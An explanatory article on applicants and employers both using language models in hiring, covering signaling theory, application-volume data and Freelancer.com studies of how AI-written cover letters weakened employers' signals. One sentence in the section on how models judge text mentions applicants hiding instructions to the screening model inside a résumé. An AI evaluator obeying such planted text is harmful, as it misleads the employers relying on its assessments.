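# AI arms races between applicants and evaluators who both use language models

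## How two-sided use of language models works

In hiring, university admissions, peer review and procurement, one party submits a piece of writing and another reads it and makes a decision. Both now use language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text on request. A job applicant can ask a model for a cover letter, and the employer can ask a model, sometimes the same one, to sort the letters that come in. Authors and reviewers of scientific papers do much the same. Recruiters and journalists often call this an arms race because each side's use of the models gives the other a reason to use them more.

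Economists had terms for such exchanges well before language models existed. The sender, such as an applicant, student, author or bidder, submits text to be judged. The receiver, or evaluator, reads it and decides. The receiver cares about something it cannot see directly, such as whether an applicant can do the work, and has to infer it from the submission. A signal is anything that allows such an inference.

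### When a letter tells an employer something

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an employer can trust a signal. His main example was education. Employers could use a degree to identify able people even if it taught nothing useful for the job, provided that getting it took able people less effort, time or money than it took others, and took the others too much to be worthwhile.

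The same reasoning applies to a cover letter. Suppose a job is worth 100 to whoever gets it, and half the applicants are able and half are weak, but the employer can't tell which are which. Writing a letter tailored to the advertisement takes an able applicant effort worth 40, because she knows the work and has something to say about it. A weak applicant has to do more research and rewriting, which takes effort worth 120. If the employer hires people who send tailored letters, an able applicant gains 100 − 40 = 60 by writing one. A weak applicant would lose 20, so he doesn't write one. Economists say that the two types separate, meaning that they send different signals. When the employer receives a tailored letter, she can raise her estimate that the applicant is able from 50% to 100%, even if she learns nothing from the letter's contents.

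Now let a language model cut both costs to 1. Anyone who gets the job comes out 99 ahead, so everyone writes. The types now pool, which means that they send the same signal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a letter-writer is able is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is where the employer started.

The letter stops working as a signal when the weak applicant's cost of writing it falls below the value of the job. Lower costs alone do not cause this. If the model had cut the able applicant's cost to 5 but the weak applicant's only to 105, the letter would still distinguish them, and able applicants would save 35 each. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the tools help weak applicants more than strong ones, which cannot be determined from this example.

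Able applicants and the employer lose when the letter no longer separates able applicants from weak ones, while weak applicants gain. Suppose there are as many jobs as able applicants, and the employer, with nothing else to go on, now fills them by lot. An able applicant's expected gain falls from 60 to 49 (half of 100, minus 1 for the letter). A weak applicant's rises from 0 to 49, and half of the employer's hires are now weak. Applicants still can't safely skip the letter, because an employer who gets one from everybody else may take its absence as a bad sign.

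In April 2023, the short-term remote job marketplace Freelancer.com launched, without warning, a tool that turned a job post into a tailored letter with one click. Workers on membership plans, which started at $8.95 a month, could use it at no extra charge, and employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) found that workers sent most of the drafts with little or no editing, and that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by about half.

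### Why both sides adopt anyway

If the tools can leave able applicants worse off, it may seem odd that they use them. But no applicant chooses for the whole market. Take two equally good applicants competing for a job worth 100, and a writing tool that costs 10. If neither uses it, or both do, each has an even chance. If only one does, the user wins. One applicant's expected payoff looks like this:

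| | Rival does not use the tool | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use it | 50 | 0 |
| Uses it | 90 | 40 |

Using the tool gives the higher payoff in both columns. Both applicants therefore use it and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if neither had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

The argument doesn't require the user to always win. Suppose the tool raises a user's chance of beating a non-user from 50% to some higher figure. At a price of 10, adopting the tool pays once that figure exceeds 60%, whatever the rival does. At a price of 1, the threshold is 51%. Real prices are closer to the second case. Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring software company Greenhouse, told Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform*, that for about $20 an applicant can buy a tool that automatically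 applies to as many Greenhouse jobs as she likes. Over 200 applications, that is ten cents each.

The example leaves out a tool's possible benefits, such as saving an evening's work or helping a capable person with poor English explain what she can do. If these benefits are included, two-sided adoption could leave both applicants better off.

### More applications, and then software to read them

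When letters take less effort to write, people send more applications as well as writing them differently. If the effort of writing a letter is valued at 40 and the job at 100, applying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 40%. If the effort falls to 1, any chance above 1% is enough. Evaluators therefore receive more applications from people who are unlikely to succeed.

The time needed to read an application has not fallen in the same way. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from the recruiting-software firm Ashby showing that recruiters handled roughly 100 applications per hire in early 2021 and 291 more recently. At five minutes each, 100 applications take a little over eight hours to read, and 291 take about twenty-four. (The Ashby report that Walker links to is labeled 2023, so the higher number may be older than the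 article.) An employer can pay for more readers, read less of each application, or use software for the first reading. Employers have generally not paid for more readers. *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, from Gem, another recruiting-software company, reports that recruiting teams are 14% smaller than in 2021, with 93% more applications per recruiter. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026) describes recruiters using AI as a first filter because they get more applications than they can review by hand.

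Applicants who hear nothing back send even more applications, which pushes employers to automate further. Chait calls this cycle an "AI doom loop". Everyone in it acts sensibly given what the others do.

Estimates of how many applications employers receive vary by source, and most come from companies that sell hiring software and draw on their own customers' data. Workday (2026), which sells personnel software, released its latest workforce report in October, and Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), from a seller of résumé checks, repeats its numbers. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the United States. HR Dive (2026) reports counts from another vendor, Employ, and BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* (2026) reports counts from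 a fourth, ICIMS. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British employers' body that has surveyed its field since 1991, is the only source here that is not a vendor.

| Who counted | What they counted | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, relayed by Past the Bots | Applicants per filled role (median) | 69 | 58 a year earlier |
| Greenhouse | Applications per hire, US, January to August 2026 | 194 | From 249 in January to 199 in August |
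| Ashby, cited by Walker | Applications per hire | 291 | About 100 in early 2021 |
| Employ, reported by HR Dive | Applications per job, 2025 | 258 | 207 in 2024 |
| ICIMS, reported by BioSpectrum Jobs | Applicants per open role, 2026 | 31 | Application volume down 10% in April |
| ISE | Applications per UK graduate vacancy | 140 | 86 in 2022/3 |

The figures range from 31 to 291, which is too wide to average. They differ partly because they measure different things. A median is barely affected by the few jobs that attract thousands of applications, while a count per hire includes applications to openings that close with nobody hired, which are a third of all openings in Greenhouse's data. The figures also differ partly because they cover different employers. Greenhouse's large corporate customers get 171 applications per hire, and its small customers get 474. Application volume has clearly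 risen since 2021, but it is less certain that it is still rising. Greenhouse's customers saw flat application numbers from January to August 2026, while hires rose 27.7%.

AI is also not the only cause of the crowding. ISE's figure for applications per vacancy had already risen from 38 in 2002/3 to 86 in 2022/3, when chatbots had barely arrived, and Tyler (2026), in *The application explosion*, still gives 140. Jobs are also scarce. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, notes that monthly hiring in the United States is near a ten-year low. That 30% increase is measured from the years before the pandemic, whereas Munis (2026), in *‘It feels challenging to break through’*, reports from LinkedIn that applicants per open role have doubled since spring 2022. The baselines differ, but such a gap would be expected if fewer openings caused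 a good part of the crowding.

Some writers also repeat old figures as if they were current. In July 2026, Royle wrote that British employers had received more than 1.2 million applications "last year" for fewer than 17,000 graduate roles. That total comes from the ISE survey that Times Higher Education's *Record competition, lower salaries in ‘tough’ graduate job market* covered in October 2024.

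### How a model judges text

Employers used software to filter applications before language models existed. An applicant tracking system, the database in which employers store applications, extracts job titles, dates and skills and compares them with the words of the advertisement. A language model instead calculates how likely each possible next word is in a given text, adds one, and repeats the process. To evaluate an application, the employer's software gives the model the advertisement, the application and an instruction, and uses the reply as the assessment.

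The simplest instruction is to give a score, say from 1 to 10. The software can take the number in the reply, or it can average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%, the weighted average is 7.4. For their research, Galdin and Silbert, two economists who also studied Freelancer.com, asked a model whether a letter fitted a job post and used the probability of "yes" as their measure of fit.

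Scores tend to bunch, so a hundred competent letters may all get a 7 or 8. Another approach is to show the model two applications and ask which is better. This can reveal finer differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing each of 69 applicants with every other takes 2,346 comparisons, so in practice the software would run only some of them.

An employer can also give the model a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, such as up to five for experience with a named program and up to three for finished projects. The model scores each criterion and the software adds up the scores. A person can check these scores more easily than a single overall score. But the applicant's model can infer the likely criteria from the job advertisement and write the application to fit them.

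In pairwise comparison, models often give a different answer when the same two texts appear in the opposite order. Researchers call this an order effect. If a model prefers letter A when A comes first and letter B when B comes first, it has picked the first letter both times, and its verdict doesn't show which is better. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders, then either average the results or discard the pairs where the answer flips. This doubles the number of comparisons. Order effects can distort research as well as hiring. If an experimenter always put the AI-written letter first, a model's bias toward the first text would look like a preference for AI writing.

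An applicant can also take the cruder approach of hiding an instruction to the model in the résumé, because the model receives the application in the same input as the employer's instructions. Greenhouse found that 65% of American hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, according to Fortune (2025), but that figure covers scripted interview answers and deepfakes as well as hidden prompts.

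However accurate an evaluator is, it can assess only the text it is given. In the letter example, after the costs fall to 1, the employer would still be at 50% even if a model graded every letter perfectly for tailoring.

### How common AI is on each side of hiring

According to Past the Bots, Workday found that 84% of job seekers used AI tools in their search, the highest recent figure for applicants. That could include asking a chatbot which companies to try. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) cites Greenhouse data in which 78% of candidates in Britain, Ireland and Germany use AI to tailor applications. In July 2025, the job board operator iHire asked 1,421 American job seekers whether they had used AI to write or customise a résumé or cover letter, and only 29.3% had, up from 17.3% a year before (iHire, 2025). The Greenhouse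 and iHire questions are nearly the same, but the results differ by almost fifty percentage points, presumably in part because the surveys covered different countries and respondents. No published figure establishes the true rate.

Surveys of this kind also count people, and someone who tried AI once counts the same as someone who uses it daily. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues could count letters. Of the workers with access to the tool, 64.6% used it at least once, yet it produced 16.8% of all letters in the data. (That total includes workers without access, and the 16.8% misses anything written with ChatGPT.)

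The figure commonly cited for employers is "nearly 90%", which Stoller (2026), in *Robots screening robots*, gives as the share of companies that screen candidates with AI. It probably comes from the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), an article promoting one company's AI interviewer, which puts the share at 88%. The Forum's 2026 article links to that page for its own "almost 90%", but uses the figure for companies that use AI anywhere in recruitment. None of the three articles identifies a survey of companies as the source of its figure.

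Burleigh's figure that 99% of hiring managers use AI comes from a 2025 report by the staffing and consulting company Insight Global, and it counts any use in hiring, including scheduling. Hirevue, which sells AI interviews, surveyed more than 3,100 hiring managers for its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) and reported that 77% of HR teams use AI at least weekly.

SHRM, the American professional body for human-resources staff, reports a much lower figure of 27% for organisations that use AI in recruiting, which includes writing job advertisements. Its 2026 research surveyed more than 1,900 HR professionals, according to House (2026) in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*. SHRM counts organisations, most of which are small, and found 60% adoption among those with 5,000 or more employees. A survey of hiring managers may well draw more heavily on big firms.

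Estimates are also lower when surveys ask only about screening. Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports a 2026 poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder. In the poll, 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said they use it to screen or rank applications. If the 35% refers only to companies that use AI, the share of the whole sample is about 28%. Greenhouse's own 2025 figure, in UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, was 25% of hiring managers. A quarter to a third is a far better estimate than 90%, and even that is an upper bound for language models, since respondents may well count older keyword filters as AI.

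Applicants can encounter automated evaluation more often than these shares suggest. Greenhouse found that about 63% of American job seekers have had an interview with an AI system, a figure both Burleigh and Walker cite. If a quarter of employers screen with AI, someone who applies to ten at random has a 94% chance of applying to at least one that does.

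## The case that cheap writing destroys the signal

The cover letter in the earlier example stopped working as a signal once weak applicants could write it with little effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) argues that something very similar happened at Freelancer.com. It compares the market before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using internal records that the site provided. The records run from January 2021 to July 2024 and include the text of applications and the time of each click. The paper concludes that tailored letters used to help employers find able workers, and that language models ended this.

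The study's sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application consists of a short letter and a bid, the worker's proposed price for the job. The site ranks applications mostly by the worker's reputation there, ignoring the letter and the bid, and the employer may then hire someone. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a little information beyond the bid is valuable to them. The study considers only applicants' use of AI and assumes that employers read applications themselves.

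### Measuring tailoring and effort

In the November 2025 version of the paper, Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by giving each letter and its job post to Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, which scored the letter 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concern tailoring: whether the letter gives evidence that the worker read the post, wrote for this particular job, understood its goal, understood its difficulty, and has a plan for it. The other four concern relevant skills, experience, clear English and professional tone. These four count half as much because a worker can write one letter that does well on them and send it to many employers. The total runs from 0 to 18.

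Copied letters could get high tailoring scores they didn't deserve, so Galdin and Silbert set all five of a letter's scores to zero if changing less than 4% of it would turn it into another letter by the same worker. They also compared the model with human readers on a small set of letters, and found that it differed from a reader no more than two readers differed from each other. They decided against the more obvious method of training a program on letters that had won jobs, because what wins a job depends on whether employers trust letters, which is what they wanted to find out.

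They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her sending the application. They had usable times, between four seconds and twelve minutes, for about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT, the average was just under a minute and a half, for a 93-word post and an 89-word letter. The signal was therefore only a minute or two of a worker's attention, which is also why it was so easy to fake.

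### What changed after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert estimated the dollar value of tailoring with a statistical model that predicts which applicant an employer picks. The model uses each worker's tailoring score, bid, reputation and country, and how soon she found the post. Before ChatGPT, one more point of tailoring improved a worker's chances about as much as cutting her bid by $9. One standard deviation of tailoring, a measure of how widely scores spread, was worth $25.67. Employers valued tailoring much more than good writing in general. The same calculation gave $26.92 for the tailoring questions alone and $6.58 for the general questions alone.

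Employers have no use for a letter in itself, so they must have been inferring something from it, and the data suggest it was effort. When the same worker spent longer on an application, her letter's tailoring score went up. Among workers who got the job, those with more tailored letters were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. In that second relationship, the coefficient on tailoring falls by 41% after controlling for time spent on the application, or by about three-quarters if the times are also adjusted for how quickly each worker writes. A tailored letter was mostly evidence that the applicant had made an effort, and applicants who did so tended to put effort into the job too.

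The next table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data, which began in late March 2024. The dollar figures cover only the applications that employers probably looked at, which Galdin and Silbert infer from clicks, rankings and arrival times.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one standard deviation of tailoring, as a cut in the bid | $25.67 | $14.85 |
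| Value of one standard deviation of reputation, as a cut in the bid | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in tailoring score when the same worker doubles her time | +0.43 | +0.35 without the site's AI tool, −0.24 with it |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job per point of tailoring | +1.6 percentage points | +0.25, indistinguishable from zero |

The last two rows matter most to the case. Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 on the scale, against 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on them scored lower, perhaps because they were replacing the tool's sentences with their own. The final row rests on only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 in the earlier period, but the margin of error is far too small to explain the fall. The time a worker spent on her application still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before. Conscientious workers still did better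 work, but employers could no longer identify them by their letters.

Letters differed more than they used to, whereas in the simple example they all came to look alike. The standard deviation of the tailoring score rose from 2.96 to 4.63. But the differences now had a lot to do with who used a tool, and an employer learns little about a worker's diligence from that.

Employers seem to have gradually learned to give tailoring less weight. Before ChatGPT, three extra points of tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The effect began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and dropped to about 10% after the site introduced its own tool.

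Cui and colleagues found a similar fall in tailoring's influence on employers on the same site, and *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models made cover letters less informative in field experiments with human recruiters. The models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this won them no extra interviews because the improvement was mainly in the standard parts of the letter, which matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good human-written letters more. The mechanism was slightly different at Freelancer.com, where the tool produced the kind of tailoring that employers had valued.

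### A model of the market

None of this shows who would lose a job and who would gain one if letters stopped being a useful signal. The before-and-after comparison also mixes the loss of that signal with language models' other effects on coding work in those years, such as making some programmers faster and some jobs unnecessary. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. The model works in four steps.

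1. A worker finds a job post. She knows her own ability, *a*, and her cost, *c*, the lowest payment for which she would do the job.
2. She chooses a bid, *b*, and how much effort, *e*, to put into the letter.
3. Her effort produces a letter with some tailoring score. More effort gives a higher score on average, with diminishing returns, and luck comes into it too.
4. The employer sees the score, the bid, and visible characteristics such as reputation and country, but neither effort nor ability. He estimates how able workers with that score and those characteristics usually are, weighs this against the price, and hires the best prospect or nobody.

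If *P* is her chance of getting the job, the worker's expected gain is

P × (b − c) − e² / (2 × exp(a)).

The first part is her profit if she gets the job, multiplied by the chance that she does. The second is the cost of writing the letter, which she bears whether or not she is hired. The model assumes that this cost falls as *a* rises, which is Spence's condition for a signal to work. More able workers therefore put in more effort and write better letters on average.

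The site's records don't include workers' abilities or costs, so Galdin and Silbert infer both from workers' choices. Suppose a worker bids $149 and has a 2% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar she bids would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain her 2 cents on average (2% of $1). If her bid is the best she can make, the lower chance of winning must also lose her 2 cents on average. That is true only if her profit from the job would be $100, so her cost is $49. The same reasoning gives her ability. If one more minute on the letter would raise her chance by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth 10 cents to her. Since she stopped there, she must dislike the extra effort about as much as losing 10 cents. A worker with the same prospects who stopped sooner must find the effort harder, so the model counts her as less able.

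"Ability" here thus means only how easily someone can put effort into an application, so a mediocre programmer with a free afternoon might look able. Still, the estimates do seem to capture something employers had reason to want. Among workers who got the job, a one-standard-deviation increase in estimated ability goes with a chance of a five-star rating that is about six or seven percentage points higher, by a calculation from the paper's coefficients.

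The estimates suggest that letters were important. Employers would pay $52.16 for one more standard deviation of ability, when the average winning bid was $113. A worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more to them than one at the 20th. Employers could tell little about ability without the letter, because differences between groups defined by reputation, country and time of arrival explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. The tailoring score was a much better guide, with a correlation with ability of 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

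The remaining estimate is the correlation between a worker's ability and her cost, which is a weak 0.19. Able workers on Freelancer.com tend to be slightly more expensive, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. When employers can't judge ability, they rely more on price, and jobs go to workers who can afford to bid low. Competition on price therefore works against able workers and makes the loss of the signal worse. If able workers were cheaper, employers would end up hiring them anyway, and losing the letters would do little harm.

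### Hiring without letters

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without letters. Workers choose only a bid, and employers judge each worker's ability by the average for workers with the same visible characteristics. This represents a market in which anyone can produce a perfectly tailored letter without effort.

In this simulation employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The changes are largest among expensive workers:

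| | Cheapest fifth of workers | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lose most because they had depended on their letters to justify their bids. Able workers with low costs can compete on price, but they also lose because employers no longer know they are able. The correlation between ability and cost therefore can't be the whole explanation. Incapable workers with high costs gain most in percentage terms, though from a very low base.

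The effects on welfare are much smaller. Average wages fall by 5%, and the share of jobs that end in a hire (excluding those that employers abandon for other reasons) falls by 1.5%. Workers' surplus, what they earn beyond their costs, falls by 4%. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because they pay lower wages but hire worse workers on average. Total surplus falls by 1%.

The large change in who gets hired causes only a small total loss, partly because a lower wage is a loss to the worker and an equal gain to the employer. Less able workers also tend to have lower costs, which offsets some of the employer's loss. And applicants no longer have to write letters, which saves effort, since signalling can take a great deal of it. Frankel and Kartik, in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate the share of the surplus that people use up by signalling when the signal separates them perfectly.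 For a standard family of cases, it is B / (B + S), where B measures how steeply the reward rises as others think better of the sender, and S measures how steeply the cost advantage of better types rises. If the two are equal, signalling uses up half the surplus, some of which a society recovers when it loses the signal.

A loss of 1% might therefore be compatible with a serious injustice. The employer's savings are little consolation to an able worker who loses a fifth of her jobs to people who would do them worse.

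### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulation describes a market in which letters carry no information, but in the real market they still carried some in July 2024. Employers treated a standard deviation of tailoring as worth $14.85, a bit more than half the earlier figure, and the site's own tool had written only about 14% of applications since ChatGPT's release. (Nobody can count those written with ChatGPT itself.) Among workers who didn't use the tool, those who spent longer still wrote more tailored letters. So the simulation's 19% and 14% figures are better read as estimates of what would happen if the signal disappeared and nothing replaced it than of what had already happened.

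The simulation also excludes anything that could replace the written signal. Its employers can't ask for a test task, talk to candidates for longer, or hire someone for a trial day, although real employers can message applicants before choosing. Galdin and Silbert suggest that platforms might turn to better screening or short trial jobs. The simulation keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, which is the right way to isolate the signal but makes the results a poor forecast of what would happen in a real market.

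The observed changes are compatible with the model but aren't strong evidence for it. The average winning bid fell from $113.24 to $107.98, or 4.6%, close to the 5% in the simulation. But applications per job more than doubled over the same period, from 29 to 63, and that much competition could have pushed prices down on its own. The lowest bidder won 24% of filled jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, which seems inconsistent with a market that has come to depend on price. The crowding makes this change hard to interpret too, because any given bidder is less likely to win against 62 rivals than against 28.

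The share of posted jobs that ended in a hire fell by 3%, and the completion rate by 1%. The completion rate is too insensitive to show whether the market became less meritocratic, so its small fall isn't good evidence that employers avoided hiring much worse people. Even if the average hire became worse by a fifth of a standard deviation, the link between ability and five-star ratings above implies that the share of such ratings would fall by little more than one percentage point.

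The change in the value of reputation fits the theory better. Employers who can't learn from letters should pay more attention to other information, and the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose from $27.96 to $46.24. In the simulation this hurts newcomers, since a good letter used to be one of the few things they could offer. Employers hire workers with no history on the site 6.7% less often and those with the best reputations 2.2% more often.

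One result does not fit the simplest version of this argument. Among applications with equal tailoring, bids and reputations, employers were more likely to choose those written with the site's tool, even though they couldn't see who had used it. The advantage was equivalent to lowering the bid by about $23. Perhaps workers who pay for a membership are more serious about freelancing, or perhaps the tool's letters appeal to employers in ways the tailoring score doesn't measure. Either way, using the tool does not seem to have hurt individual workers, even though it helped weaken the signal.

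Finally, applicants may not save time on letters overall. The simulation assumes that writing takes no effort and that the number of applicants stays fixed. In the actual data, 29 applicants per job spent about 1.5 minutes each before ChatGPT, or some 43 minutes in total. Afterwards, 63 applicants spent about 1.1 minutes each, or some 68 minutes in total. (These totals assume that the applications without usable times were similar to the rest.) The model also leaves out the time employers spend reading, so the true loss could well exceed 1%.

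### How gaming muddies a signal

Galdin and Silbert compare a market with informative letters to a market with none. Most real signals fall in between, and two other economists, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, have a theory of how a signal gradually becomes less informative. The theory is not specific to AI, and their examples are credit scores, search rankings and school tests.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two ways. Each person has a natural action, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can improve on it. The evaluator wants to know the natural action but sees only the combined result. As the stakes rise, or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

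A later model makes this exact. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the observed result *x* as

x = η + m × β × γ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, *m* is how easy the signal is to manipulate, and β is how much weight the evaluator puts on it. Suppose that Ann would naturally score 7 and Bob 5, and that Ann's gaming ability is 0 and Bob's is 3. If the evaluator ignores the score, neither has any reason to game it, and Ann is ahead by 7 to 5. If the evaluator relies on it fully, with β and *m* both equal to 1, Bob is ahead by 8 to 7.

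The trouble comes from the difference in their gaming abilities. If Ann's were also 3, she would score 10 to Bob's 8, and the evaluator could subtract 3 from everyone's score without losing any information. The problem doesn't arise in Spence's model either, because people there differ in only one hidden respect and the better ones can always raise their signal more easily, so the order stays intact. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a high score may come from a good candidate or from a good gamer, and the evaluator can't tell which.

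In the simplest case, where natural actions and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated, the correlation between the score and the natural action is 1 / √(1 + m²β²). Here *m* is how easily the signal can be manipulated and β is the weight evaluators give the score. With *m* = 1, evaluators who keep adjusting the weight to fit the latest data will settle at β = 0.68, where the correlation is 0.83. If the signal is twice as easy to manipulate (*m* = 2), they settle at β = 0.5 and the correlation falls to 0.71, so they learn less from the score even though they rely on it less. In this model, easier manipulation weakens the signal gradually and destroys it only in the limit.

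Frankel and Kartik conclude from this that an evaluator who can commit in advance should put less weight on the score than the data seem to justify. In the case where *m* = 1, the best weight is 0.59 instead of 0.68. People then game the score less, it becomes more informative, and the average squared error falls by about 9%. But once people have responded, the weight that best fits the data is 0.74, and the evaluator has to keep using 0.59. In a competitive market she probably can't, because a bank or college that ignores useful information will lose out to others that use it.

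Language models make letters easier to manipulate, which raises *m*, but their effect on differences in gaming ability is less clear. At Freelancer.com, only paying members had the one-click tool, so it helped only some workers, and in theory that should make letters less informative. If everyone had an equally good tool, those differences might shrink, and letters could in principle become more informative than before. But the equation assumes that gaming adds to the natural action without replacing it. A tool that writes the whole letter replaces what the worker would have written, so employers can't recover it by subtracting a constant.

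The theory also assumes that the evaluator doesn't care about gaming ability, which can be wrong. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) uses a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. When the stakes were high, the gap between rich and poor students widened, as one would expect if richer families paid for preparation. Yet the scores also predicted college performance better, presumably because the ability to prepare for an exam helps at university. Frankel and Kartik allow for this, and find that their advice can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability. An employer who wants someone skilled at working with language models might likewise learn something from a letter written with one, provided that writing it took more skill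 than clicking a button.

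## The case that AI can preserve or improve what evaluators learn

A letter written with AI can still help an employer if good applicants benefit more from the tool than weak ones do. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, modeled this idea and tested it on people who wrote job applications and start-up pitches with ChatGPT. Optimists also point out that employers can use AI themselves, for instance to interview every applicant instead of relying on letters. Galdin and Silbert's simulation leaves out both possibilities.

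### When AI adds information and when it removes it

In the model, the quality of a letter or pitch is

s = a + e_n + G × e_g + ε.

Here *s* is the signal, *a* is the sender's effort and e_n is her expertise, which the receiver wants to know. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, e_g is the boost AI gives this sender, and ε is noise, such as a good or bad day. The receiver knows whether AI is available but not how much it helped any one sender.

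The receiver learns nothing from effort in this model. Effort is equally hard for everyone and improves everyone's letter equally, so all senders choose the same amount and the receiver subtracts it. At Freelancer.com, by contrast, a tailored letter was mostly evidence of effort. This difference matters for the optimistic case because AI can replace an hour of work much more easily than knowledge of a field. Someone who knows data science may be better at telling ChatGPT what to write and at noticing when it writes nonsense.

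The receiver's average squared error is

(1 − ρ²) × σ_n²,

where σ_n² is the variance of expertise (how much senders differ) and ρ is the correlation between signal and expertise. If ρ is 0, the receiver can only guess the average, and her error is the whole variance. If ρ is 1, she makes no error.

AI changes ρ in a way that depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, σ_ng. The covariance is positive if experts tend to get larger boosts and negative if non-experts do. With AI available,

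ρ² = (σ_n² + σ_ng)² / [σ_n² × (σ_n² + 2σ_ng + σ_g² + σ_ε²)],

where σ_g² is the variance of the boost and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. Suppose expertise and noise both have a variance of 1, and the boost has a variance of 0.25:

| | Variance of letter quality | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| AI, covariance −0.3 | 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
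| AI, covariance +0.3 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

When the covariance is 0, AI favours neither experts nor non-experts but still does some harm, because differences in the boost add noise, as differences in gaming ability do in Frankel and Kartik's model. At −0.3, AI also closes much of the gap between the two groups. At +0.3, it widens the gap enough to outweigh the added noise. The break-even point in this example is about +0.11, so a very slight advantage for experts isn't enough.

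The table shows that similarity in writing, a common complaint about AI, is a poor test of whether information has been lost. When the covariance is 0, letters vary more than they did before AI, yet the receiver learns less. Something similar happened at Freelancer.com, where tailoring scores became more spread out but less useful.

Another advantage of the +0.3 case is that the receiver learns more while senders put in less effort. Senders in the model work harder when the receiver gives more weight to each point of quality. That weight falls from 0.50 to 0.46 because AI widens the differences between letters, so each point reflects a smaller difference in expertise.

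A very negative covariance can also make letters informative. If AI helped non-experts so much that they overtook the experts, a receiver who knew this could hire whoever wrote the worst letter. Suppose the boost has a variance of 9 and the covariance is −3, so that each extra point of expertise reduces a sender's boost by three points. Her letter then gets two points worse for each point of expertise, and the error falls to 0.20. This requires boosts to vary a lot. If expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, the variance of the boost must exceed 4 for the covariance to become negative enough. Cowgill and colleagues illustrate their result with a boost variance of 2, which is too low, and they think such a reversal is unlikely in practice. It would probably not last either, because non-experts could stop using the tool once receivers started hiring the people who wrote bad letters.

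For the more plausible positive case, Cowgill and colleagues cite an informal demonstration by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. AI improved both people's work, but it improved the artist's more because the artist could ask for specific techniques and draw comparisons from art history. The demonstration compared one expert with one novice, so it shows only that a positive covariance is possible.

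### Testing the model with ChatGPT

In spring and summer 2023, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 senders and 801 receivers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half joined a hiring experiment, where the senders had worked in either data science or management consulting. The other half joined a start-up experiment, where the senders had been entrepreneurs in either retail or education. Each sender wrote one pitch for her own field and one for the field she didn't know, trying to sound as experienced as possible in both. She then revised both with ChatGPT. This gave the researchers four pitches from each sender, and they knew which ones were backed by real experience.

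Only the senders used AI. The receivers had hired or invested in the field. Each read eight pitches, labeled to show which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the probability that each writer had really worked in the field. Receivers also rated each pitch from 1 to 5 and said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a background check on the applicant or market research on the business idea. They made 6,440 evaluations in total.

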